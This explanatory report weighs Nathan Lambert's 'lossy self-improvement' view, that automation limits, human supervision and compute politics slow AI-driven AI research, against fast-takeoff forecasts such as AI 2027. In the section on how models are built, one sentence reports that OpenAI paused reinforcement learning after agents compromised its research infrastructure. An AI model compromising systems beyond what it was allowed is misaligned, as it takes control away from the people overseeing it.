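# Lossy self-improvement: do human and resource bottlenecks slow AI that improves AI?

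## How AI models are built, and the simple argument for runaway progress

Lossy self-improvement, a term the AI researcher Nathan Lambert coined in March 2026, is a view of what happens when AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Lambert argues that better models speed up research, but that some of the gain is lost from one generation to the next because automation covers only part of the work, people have to supervise it, and research groups compete for the same computing power. The rival forecast is a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman in months or a few years. Both views start from how companies build models today and from a short argument, first made sixty years ago, about what happens once machines help with that work.

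### From an idea to a finished model

The glossary of Harvard's Belfer Center defines a large language model as a deep learning model that learns from large bodies of text to generate and interpret text, typically by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Frontier models are the most capable large language models at any given time, and the best-known ones are made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. For example, it can write code, run it, read the result and continue without a person typing each step.

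*Technical primer*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026, describes how AI agents and people now divide the work. Agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The division varies considerably between stages of the work.

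A new model begins as a list of possible changes to the last one, such as a different network layout, cleaner data or a better training signal. People mostly draw up that list and rank it. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its researchers use agents, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output in August 2026. Some systems do handle a whole research project. The AI Scientist, presented in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026), thinks up a project, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference, but the workshop accepts 70 per cent of submissions, and producing a publishable paper is easier than finding an idea that improves a frontier model.

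Researchers next test ideas on small models before trying them at full size. They code the change, train one small model with it and one without, compare the two, and repeat at a larger size if the result looks good. Agents have changed this stage a great deal. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though the company also had more chips, so the increase wasn't all due to agents. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during the year, and one team stopped holding them.

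Pretraining is the long, expensive run that follows. The network contains billions of parameters, numbers that together determine its output. *Understanding AI* compares them to knobs, and training to a loop that turns each knob slightly on every pass through the data. People decide how large the model will be and what data it trains on. Agents write much of the supporting code for the run, and at OpenAI they increasingly monitor the run itself, catching faults as they appear and correcting them.

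A freshly pretrained network continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks, and post-training fixes that. In instruction tuning, the model learns from many examples of tasks with correct responses. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives scores, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. The sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) attributes much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check each answer. People choose the tasks and decide what counts as success, but AI agents can help build the training material. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) lists dataset creation among the jobs AI can already do, along with software engineering and open-ended optimisation of a defined metric.

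Throughout this process, researchers test each version's abilities and check it for unsafe behaviour, and agents do a growing share of the work of coding and running these tests. Someone then has to read the results and decide whether to commit a large block of chips to a full training run. This is risky because a change that helped a small model may not help a large one. OpenAI says that people make this decision and also decide whether to pause or deploy a system. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy.

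Real projects don't follow this sequence neatly. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, sorts the work by activity rather than by training stage, partly because jobs such as writing experiment code turn up in every stage. It divides six activities (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) into more than sixty tasks. Each task gets a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves.

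The amount of work delegated to AI has grown very fast. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog's summary of a letter from AISI to the prime minister, puts the November figure at nearly six, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reported in August that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision. Five months earlier the share was 1 per cent, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from an AI governance think tank.

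However, an agent-workday measures running time, and an agent may get much more or much less done in eight hours than a researcher does in a day. Agents also still need steering. Over the six months to July, more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these counts.

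### Measuring the inputs and the result

AI laboratories use computing power, or "compute", in three ways. Training compute goes into the final model. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, most of which never reach a final model. Inference compute runs finished models, whether for customers or as research agents inside the company. The same chips can often serve any of these purposes, so using more for one tends to leave fewer for the others.

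Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when a new recipe reaches the same level with half the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures it by the training compute needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that compute by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly a factor of 2.5 a year. This figure covers only pretraining to one old and modest target, and the paper notes that a fuller account would include the skills users see.

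Capability is harder to measure, and two metrics are the most widely used. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI.

The other measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50 per cent, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A four-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work, which the model may finish in minutes. Epoch AI objects that the underlying tests cover tasks such as fine-tuning a small model but leave out much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion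 of success.

### The simple argument

With these terms in place the case for runaway progress takes only a few lines.

1. AI research is intellectual work, and AI systems can do a growing share of it.
2. A company can copy a trained model and run the copies side by side, so each task that AI masters brings a large new supply of research labour.
3. More research labour finds better algorithms, and better algorithms give a more capable model, even on the same chips.
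4. The more capable model is also a better researcher, so the next round begins with more labour of higher quality.
5. Each round is therefore larger and faster than the one before.

Today's versions of the argument rely mostly on the second step. GovAI's paper says that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research and suggests that automation could add the equivalent of millions. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay, predicted that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, with most of the added workers being AI systems that need no sleep.

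Suppose, for illustration, that the first round of research takes twelve months and each new model makes research one and a half times as fast. The second round then takes eight months, the third a little over five, and the total never exceeds thirty-six months, however many rounds there are. This is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense used by Cunningham and colleagues, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. But if each improvement also takes one and a half times as much research to find as the last, every round lasts twelve months and progress is steady. If the research needed grows faster than that, the rounds get longer.

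I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, made the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". His argument did not rely on any premise about chips or data, and he did not say how hard the next design would be to find.

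Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" and may have originated it. He imagined a "seed AI", a program that could find flaws in its own source code and rewrite itself to be more intelligent, then use that intelligence to find more flaws. In a 2008 blog post, he argued that this loop should either stall quickly or accelerate rapidly. Steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

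Today's models are poor candidates for a seed AI. Their abilities depend on billions of parameters set by training, which neither people nor models can edit line by line as they would a program. Instead, a model helps improve the training recipe, the company trains a successor, and the successor helps with the next recipe. Each cycle requires experiments, chips and time, whereas Yudkowsky's program would need to do little more than rewrite its own code.

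### Three meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

People have since used the term, usually shortened to RSI, for quite different claims. A note by two METR researchers who worked on the economics paper compares these uses. All of them involve feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, count any such feedback as RSI. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve the term for a process that AI has fully automated, and AISI likewise describes it as full automation with no human intervention. Lambert instead requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

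RSI has already begun by the first standard but not by the second, since people still set priorities and approve large runs. The third standard concerns pace, and it can be met without the second, or the second without it. A laboratory could automate all of its research and still slow down because good ideas had become scarce, or it could speed up every year with people still involved. Two experts who disagree about whether RSI has begun may therefore agree on the facts and be using different standards.

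This report uses "RSI" in the broad sense of AI improving AI in a loop, and "full automation" for the narrower case. Cunningham and colleagues use a more exact term for the question of pace, "self-sustaining acceleration", which means AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. In their models, whether this happens depends on the combined strength of the feedback loops.

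### Premises that could fail

*When AI Builds AI* (2026) reports on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. The participants reached no consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau. CSET warns that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because the participants held different assumptions about how AI research works. The simple argument depends on several such assumptions.

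The simple argument assumes that AI can learn every part of AI research. AI gets quick, checkable feedback on the code it writes, but much less on research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the compute. The argument also assumes that running more copies of an AI produces more research, although a thousand agents with the same training may all try the same thing.

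The argument also depends on what limits research. If the limit is labour, millions of new researchers would greatly speed up progress. If it is experiment compute, training compute or good data, they may spend much of their time waiting for it. The argument doesn't account for improvements becoming harder to find, either. A LessWrong post, *the low hanging fruit of ai self improvement*, draws the returns as an S-curve: early systems are too weak to help much, late ones have little left to discover, and each unit of intelligence put in yields more than one unit back only in the middle.

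Laboratories also have to hand over the work to AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could do as well and as cheaply as people from research that AI actually does, because slow adoption or regulation may keep people in the job. The last step of the argument also depends on skill at AI research carrying over to other work. Models might become very good at optimising algorithms and improve much less elsewhere. AI research could then speed up inside a company while the models' usefulness in a hospital or on a building site grew no faster than before.

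## The case for lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert trains language models, and his doubts about a fast takeoff come mostly from that work. In January 2026, the Lex Fridman Podcast introduced him as the post-training lead at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, and the author of *The RLHF Book*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) uses people's preferences between answers as the training signal. Ai2 builds open models on a much smaller budget than OpenAI or Anthropic has. Lambert therefore knows first-hand how many parts of a training recipe have to fit together, but he knows the largest companies only as an outsider.

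He made his case in *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay published on 22 March 2026 in his newsletter, Interconnects. He agreed with much of what believers in fast takeoff say. He wrote that two or three companies had pulled ahead of the rest and that coding assistants had brought very hard engineering problems within reach, and he expected at least a year of rapid progress at the frontier. But he rejected the inference that models will then keep accelerating progress on their own.

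### Three conditions for a runaway loop

According to Lambert, RSI in the strong sense has three requirements. The loop must be closed, so that models keep improving themselves and producing further models. It must amplify itself, with each generation bringing a bigger improvement than the last. It must also run without losing efficiency, because friction would otherwise turn exponential growth into a sigmoid, a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens.

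A loss at every step can make the speed of research level off instead of exploding. The earlier illustration assumed a twelve-month first round and a steady gain of 50 per cent per model. If the gain instead halves each time, the first model adds 50 per cent to the speed of research, the second 25 per cent and the third 12.5 per cent. Research then levels off at about 2.4 times its original pace, with each round taking about five months. People inside such a company would still notice an enormous change.

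Lambert says friction breaks all three conditions. He doesn't say which frictions break which conditions, but it's fairly easy to work out.

### Research that comes with a score

Lambert's first friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Shortly before the essay, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had released autoresearch, which lets agents run experiments directly on GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. The agents try to lower a model's test loss, its error on text held back from training. Lambert accepts that this works, since the agents have a single number to lower. But a model with lower test loss is often no more useful to the people who use it. Scaling laws, which link training compute to loss, give good reason to expect that loss will keep falling, but they don't show how much anyone would pay for the result.

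Post-training is better suited to automation, since a reinforcement learning environment (a set of tasks with automatic scoring) can usually also test the skill it trains. Lambert worries about generalisation here, since a model may get better at many things without getting better at designing experiments or building its own successor. He compares research with writing, where models have more or less stopped improving at a certain level of human taste because readers want conflicting things. Research has a much higher ceiling, but he expects models to level off there too, because the space of possible ideas is too large and the target too broad.

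Lambert's Interconnects essay gives an example from his own speciality, post-training. He expected scores on PostTrainBench, which measures how well agents can post-train a model, to rise quickly and become less and less meaningful. He estimates that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty of good post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially if the model is to keep its skills on tasks outside the training set. Agents could therefore score well on the benchmark while doing very little of the work that frontier laboratories find hard. He says the best researchers get many scalable ideas to work together, which is a different skill from optimising one metric.

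Lambert has also seen a similar promise fail. During his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, AutoML attracted a lot of excitement. It used methods such as Bayesian optimisation (a statistical way of choosing which settings to try next) to find better network designs, but it never changed his job. The comparison has limits, because AutoML searched among options that people had laid out in advance, while an agent can read papers and write new code. Lambert grants that language models will do more than AutoML did, though not enough to replace top researchers "any time soon".

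If he is right, the loop isn't closed, because people still do the part of research that has no score. It also doesn't reliably amplify itself, because a gain on one metric doesn't necessarily produce a better researcher. Much then depends on whether more of research can be scored. A reader on Interconnects asked whether researchers might eventually turn much of their work into tasks that are easy to check, where a company could add agents without much friction, but the March essay doesn't really answer this question.

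### Ten thousand agents and a few good researchers

In the simple argument, a company copies its model and gets a large research staff. Lambert thinks it would be nearly impossible to direct ten thousand copies at one problem. Similar models draw on the same range of ideas, so the copies repeat one another, and people have to assign and supervise the work.

Lambert illustrates the problem with a single researcher's work. Moving from handwritten code to autocomplete, and then to an autonomous agent, brings massive gains. Running three or four agents on separate sub-tasks still helps a lot. Not many people get more out of thirty or forty, and very few could come up with three or four hundred worthwhile tasks every day. Lambert expects models that manage other models to hit the same limit soon.

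For the general pattern he borrows Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture about how much a job gains from extra processors. If workers can share a fraction *p* of the job and there are *n* of them, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

If agents can share 80 per cent of a research project, ten agents make it about 3.6 times as fast and a hundred make it about 4.8 times as fast. No number of agents can make it more than five times as fast, because the remaining fifth takes just as long. According to Lambert, that remainder consists of the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take to run. This friction counts against the third condition, since each added agent contributes less than the one before.

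But *p* can change, and another Interconnects reader asked whether the friction in the analogy is fixed or just today's bottleneck. If better models raised the shareable part of the project from 80 to 95 per cent, the maximum speed-up would rise from five to twenty. Amdahl's law gives the ceiling for one value of *p* but doesn't predict how *p* will change. Lambert's argument therefore also depends on the claim that judgement and experiment time will remain hard to automate for years, and his evidence for this is mostly his experience of what good researchers do.

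### People decide who gets the chips

The third friction is money and office politics. An AI company raises capital, buys chips, turns them into revenue and repeats the process at a larger scale, while spending extreme sums on research. Research leaders, who have authority over both the researchers and the models, decide which projects get resources. Lambert doubts that better models will ever remove this friction.

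It applies mainly to the closed loop. The improvements agents were making in early 2026 were local optimisations, which he puts at under $1 million of resources a day. To close the loop at the frontier, a company would have to set aside billions of dollars of compute for models to run experiments from start to finish, which he thinks is unlikely. He makes this point partly to reassure people who fear losing control of AI. But in March he wrote that it "isn't a substantial friction" and would have only a very minor effect on progress by itself.

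That weight is probably right. Managers can change their minds, and a company whose agents had made good decisions for a year would have a strong commercial reason to give those agents more chips. This friction also depends on the other two, because managers are right to hold back compute if agents remain poor at open-ended research.

### The complexity brake

The three frictions build on an older idea that Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft and later the founder of Ai2, called the complexity brake. Lambert had already used it in April 2025 to argue against the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*. Allen argued that as science comes closer to understanding intelligence, each step gets harder because every advance uncovers more detail to explain. In support, the passage quoted in the Interconnects essay says that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have declined since,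 and that the anthropologist Joseph Tainter found diminishing returns to complexity in societies that later collapsed.

Allen was writing in 2011 against the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted a singularity, a point at which machine intelligence transforms civilisation, by about 2045. Kurzweil replied within days in the same magazine, *Technology Review*. He argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen thought, because the genome has to encode it and holds a fairly modest amount of information, so much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. He also accused Allen of "scientist's pessimism", arguing that specialists struggle daily with the next obstacles and so underestimate a trend that many people sustain by finding ways around them.

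The argument about the genome has little bearing on Lambert's case, because nobody builds a language model by reverse-engineering the brain. The last decade also counts against the original complexity brake, since models improved enormously while scientific understanding of intelligence lagged well behind. Lambert's version is about engineering. A frontier model has many interacting parts, and as their number grows, it becomes harder to change one without damaging another. The patent figures add little support, because patent counts depend on law and business habits as much as on invention.

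Kurzweil's remark about pessimism is harder to dismiss, because Lambert is the sort of specialist he had in mind. Someone who works every day on the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance will naturally see complexity everywhere. Lambert may be right about that complexity, but his experience can't show whether thousands of agents would get around obstacles that stop him.

### Two stages and no clear third

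Lambert expects automation to come in stages. In the first, which is already under way, agents take over engineering. They handle complicated infrastructure and keep chips busier, which lets a laboratory run more and larger experiments. He treats this as a one-time gain, because once the infrastructure runs well, it can't speed up research by the same amount again. In the next stage, agents take over basic model research. They move from writing kernels (the low-level code that runs on the chips) to choosing architectures and training settings, and they run minor experiments themselves.

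Both stages seem real to Lambert, but he sees no simple way to scale up to a third. That would require either getting useful work out of thousands of agents at once or having models make more original discoveries, such as what comes after inference-time scaling, which lets a finished model compute for longer on each problem. Two candidates are continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release, and world models, which learn to predict how an environment will behave. Lambert thinks AI help will make the industry superb at hill-climbing, meaning steady improvement on a known measure, but he worries that hill-climbing won't produce such discoveries.

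Recent history only partly supports him. He writes that "the bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential" and gives two examples, the scaling-up that produced GPT-4 in 2023 and the reasoning models that followed, beginning with OpenAI's o1. But the surge from reasoning models arrived as the surge from scaling was maturing, and sigmoids that overlap this way can add up to a curve that never flattens. His forecast therefore depends on the next surge coming late or being small.

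He expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, but he doesn't say how he measures progress, and the forecast depends on the measure. Algorithmic efficiency has grown exponentially, more than doubling each year on average. Over the same years, a capability index that gained a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in effective compute would rise in a straight line. He disagrees more clearly with proponents of fast takeoff about whether the yearly growth factor itself keeps increasing.

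### What he concedes, and the trouble with "lossy"

Lambert still expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" from AI within a few years, and he says coding tools are already abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs. In the Interconnects essay, he accepts that the next models could cross the popular threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a drop-in replacement for most remote workers. He adds that models have uneven skills, so they may never look like drop-in replacements, even where using one is far more effective than working with a person. When a reader asked for his AGI date in the comments, he answered 2026, then said AGI already existed by his own definition.

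His view therefore allows for mass disruption of office work without a takeoff. Replacing remote workers requires models to do ordinary jobs adequately, while a takeoff requires them to do the hardest parts of AI research faster and faster.

Several Interconnects readers liked the argument but disliked its name. One pointed out that the essay has nothing to do with lossy compression, which in information theory means compression that discards some of the data. Another had expected a process that improves one objective while degrading others, but found an argument that structural bottlenecks prevent recursive self-improvement. Lambert replied that he had spent a while looking for a better name and that the idea needed one to catch on.

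The objection is largely fair, and the distinction it draws is substantive. A bottleneck slows a process only until someone widens it, whereas a loss that recurs in every generation keeps reducing the gain, as in the halving example. Human supervision and contested compute are bottlenecks. The first friction is closer to a true loss, because some of each gain on a measured score disappears when the model is used for work outside the benchmark. Someone who accepts the bottlenecks but doubts the recurring loss could agree with Lambert about 2026 and still expect a takeoff later.

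### September: faster experiments, slower understanding

By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were running thousands of agents at once, and some of their employees had become much more alarmed about the pace of progress. Lambert (2026) restated all three frictions in *Where I stand on RSI*, published on 19 September. He thought the alarm came mainly from seeing agents run on that scale and from a competitive San Francisco culture that amplifies any worry about AI. Those causes might explain the alarm, but they have no bearing on whether it is justified. Lambert admitted that the companies might have seen frightening breakthroughs they hadn't published, and said he was very uncertain about it.

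He did change his mind on some points. An interview with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had convinced him that a company can speed up a lot in the short term by running huge numbers of agents on important, measurable problems. But he refused to count this as RSI. A company that doubles its agents by doubling its chips has bought more research labour, and the extra output doesn't show whether the loop could speed up without further purchases. He also doubted that companies could keep spending the same share of their compute on research as the total grew, particularly with stock market listings ahead. In March he had treated resource politics as a minor friction, but he now called it "a major factor".

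Lambert now accepted that the cycle of designing and testing experiments would soon run ten times as fast. He didn't expect the same speedup in forming hypotheses and building intuition, because much of science consists of communicating with colleagues and agreeing on standards, and he thought people would get only slightly better at understanding results. By Amdahl's law, if the experimental cycle takes up half of a team's time and nothing else changes, making it ten times as fast makes the whole project about 1.8 times as fast.

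He also said that foundational breakthroughs from an AI's imagination would change his mind and lead him to expect something less predictable and possibly unstable. At present he sees AI assistance as a way to sustain progress while scaling laws make each step exponentially more expensive. His test is usable but loose, since people could argue for years over whether a given idea was foundational.

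Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, expects much the same future as Lambert. In a LessWrong comment that Lambert quotes, Ngo predicted that people in AI safety who expect an intelligence explosion within a few years will turn out to be "directionally correct" compared with almost everyone else, but "factually wrong". Barring an extensive pause, he expects no superintelligence for at least eight years, but progress fast enough that the people with short timelines will seem to have been right. Lambert gives reasons for his view but says only that the lossy period will last "a few years". Ngo's prediction is easier to check because it has a date.

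Other researchers share Lambert's premises and reach different dates. On 11 September Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, interviewed John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, together with Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill. Lambert agreed with most of what they said about current methods. These work on problems that people know how to state, and outside mathematics they don't generalise especially well to harder, unfamiliar ones. Their forecasts then surprised him. He had GPT-6 Astra summarise them, counting from the date of the interview:

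| Threshold | O'Neill | Millidge | Schulman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can replace a remote worker for a month | About 1 year, or 2 if it must work through a browser | About 3 years for full generality | About 1 year for an "okay" version |
| Tenfold productivity for AI researchers | 5–10 years | No date of his own; finds 2 years plausible | About 2 years |
| AI better than top experts at all computer-based work | 5–10 years | About 5 years in areas laboratories focus on | 3–4 years |

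The estimates differ most on research productivity. O'Neill gives the longer estimate for a reason close to Lambert's, that people still have to absorb information and decide which experiment to run next. Millidge finds two years plausible, assuming AI can run one experiment after another and learn from the results. Even a tenfold rise in researchers' productivity would increase only the labour going into research, so overall progress could speed up by much less.

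Three days after his September post, Lambert (2026), in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, asked Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI what the companies might be seeing. Denain didn't think their published figures were strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. The most striking figure was that OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding agent, was doubling every month. This suggested to him that they were getting a lot of value from it, but some of the rise might reflect researchers switching from ChatGPT, which the figure left out. He also doubted that the companies were hiding a specific alarming result, but he thought public evidence alone made the feedback loop important enough to track.

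### October: a date for automated pretraining research

Lambert's largest apparent shift came after he spent a week in San Francisco. In March he said that language models wouldn't take jobs from top AI researchers any time soon. On 9 October, he wrote in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026) that automating pretraining research within two to three years "feels reasonable to me".

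Lambert starts from the point that much of the work has a clear measure of success. Engineers can measure training speed in tokens per second per GPU and a finished model's efficiency in cost per answer. Companies have already cut the cost of serving a model by 10 to 30 per cent after announcing its price. Within a few years, Lambert expects agents to optimise the whole system until it runs close to the chips' limits. The cost of a given level of model intelligence would then fall almost exponentially, perhaps faster than it has recently. He expects companies to use up the easy gains in a few years. Further progress in efficiency would then depend more on designing chips and models together, which takes longer.

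The prediction covers pretraining research "at least in architecture and data selection", and only for the current class of models. He thinks faster experimentation won't make models dramatically different in nature, and that they may not develop economically valuable superhuman skills outside mathematics and coding. He thinks top researchers who expect AI to surpass them soon are extrapolating from its progress in engineering, where he too expects it to become superhuman. Good ideas become more valuable as engineering gets easier.

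This is less of a reversal of the March essay than it seems, because choosing architectures already belonged to the second stage, and Lambert has now put a date on part of that stage. It is still a big concession. Architecture and data are among the main sources of the efficiency gains that fast-takeoff forecasts rely on, so handing them to agents would automate a large part of the loop. To keep his conclusion, Lambert has to hold that such research soon runs short of good ideas within the current class of models, or that the work left to people limits how fast AI improves. In a later essay on benchmarks, published in *Interconnects* on 28 October, he wrote that "hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard", which suggests that he puts more weight on the human part.

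### The doubling at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most direct challenge so far, came out on 5 November and found that the pace of the company's progress had roughly doubled. As of 2 December, Lambert's podcast feed listed no episode devoted to a reply. The latest episode, *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026), has a segment of about eleven minutes on frontier evaluations, PostTrainBench and the limits of RSI, but Lambert doesn't include METR's assessment in the episode's links.

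Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, regards the doubling as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also argues that the doubling rules out the strongest bottleneck views, on which extra research labour achieves little unless compute grows with it. He thinks a shortage of compute could still limit progress later, a version of the bottleneck view he had always found more plausible.

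Lambert never said how much acceleration he thinks is possible despite the frictions he describes. In his September summary, he denies that automated research will bring "a massive net acceleration", but a doubling of research speed may or may not count as massive. A doubling is close to the 1.8-fold speedup that a team would get from running its experimental cycle ten times faster, if that cycle takes half of its time. It is also below the 2.4-fold speedup at which research levels off if each gain is half the previous one. A second doubling, without a matching increase in compute or staff, would be much harder for him to explain.

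## The case for a fast takeoff

The people who forecast a fast takeoff have mostly accounted for Lambert's frictions, which weakens his argument. The best-known forecasts allow for scarce compute, slow experiments and agents that all think alike, so in them an enormous increase in research labour speeds up progress by a much smaller factor. They still predict superhuman AI within a few years, because the forecasters expect AI to become far better than people at choosing what to work on.

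### How AI 2027 gets from coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. In the ending where the race between companies and countries continues, OpenBrain has superintelligence by December 2027. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later because the range of plausible dates extends much further after 2027 than before it.

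Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had worked at OpenAI and had a record as a forecaster. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his co-author Scott Alexander reviewed a 2021 post in which Kokotajlo described the next five years. Kokotajlo got a good deal right, and two of his misses were too cautious. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022.

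The scenario's numbers come from a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*, in which Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027 and estimated how long the rest would take with no increase in training compute. Their progress multiplier covers only software, meaning algorithms and data. They estimated that overall progress, which also depends on training compute, would speed up about half as much.

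| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone (median) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research, faster and more cheaply | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher's whole job, faster and more cheaply | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
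| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best person | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best person | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland first guessed how long human researchers would need on a fixed supply of chips. They then simulated AI speeding up that work by a multiplier that rises from one milestone's value to the next. The medians for the three gaps add up to 118 years of human-only work, which takes about thirteen months in the simulation.

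The first multiplier shows how Kokotajlo and Lifland handle bottlenecks. With 5 per cent of its computing power, the company can run thirty superhuman coders for every human researcher, each working thirty times as fast as the company's best programmer. They assumed this would make coding about a hundred times as fast. But researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next, so Kokotajlo and Lifland looked for ways in which fast, abundant coding could save time or chips elsewhere.

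The largest gain comes from concentrating compute. Today a team that received all of a company's compute instead of a fifth of it might go only one and a half times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With near-instant coding, it might go five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that concentrating compute this way would speed up work across the company by 1.5 to 3 times. They estimated a further factor of 1.2 to 2 each from smaller experiments and less wasted compute, and 1.1 to 1.5 from more elaborate experiments. They then reduced the total by up to a fifth because copies of one model share blind spots. The product is 5.8, and they settled on 5.

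The same reasoning reduces the estimate for the next step even more. Superhuman researchers would be thirty times as fast as people and thirty times as numerous, a 900-fold increase in labour before counting their higher quality. But a researcher who works thirty times as fast has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this would cut productivity per working hour to 22 per cent, which leaves a speed-up of about 7. They multiplied by 3 for the extra numbers and 2.5 for the higher quality, then reduced the result for lack of diversity and got 26. They made a separate estimate of 24 from a survey of five current and former employees of frontier companies. When they listed the benefits one by one, as they had for coders, they got 417, which they set aside as too high.

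This forecast already includes most of what Lambert says about ten thousand agents. The adjustments go in a sensible direction, but there is very little evidence for their size. The forecasters got the 22 per cent figure by polling six AI safety researchers, then lowering the answer because frontier research needs more compute. The figure for quality came from eight acquaintances at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the forecasters added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Their 80 per cent interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

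The two largest multipliers depend on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that without better taste, limited hardware and waiting time would soon cause sharply diminishing returns. They expect AI to avoid this because they think the best possible taste is at least a thousand times as productive as that of the best people. The eight acquaintances they asked thought that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress about six times as fast as one staffed by its median researchers, and that better choice of experiments alone would account for a factor of 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland saw no sign that the benefit shrinks at the top of the human range.

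Lambert and *AI 2027* agree that the intuition of a few people limits today's research. They disagree about whether AI will develop better intuition, and that disagreement affects the forecast far more than the number of agents does.

### An explosion on a fixed supply of chips

Eth and Davidson (2025) set out the underlying argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a week before the scenario appeared. They argue that a company can use a better algorithm without building a new chip factory, so automated research could produce accelerating progress on existing chips.

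Whether progress accelerates depends on what Eth and Davidson call the returns to software research, or *r*. Kokotajlo and Lifland use a similar measure, in which each doubling of all the research done so far brings *r* doublings in the value of the AI's labour. If compute is fixed and AI does all the research, each doubling in value takes less time than the last when *r* is above one, and more time when *r* is below one.

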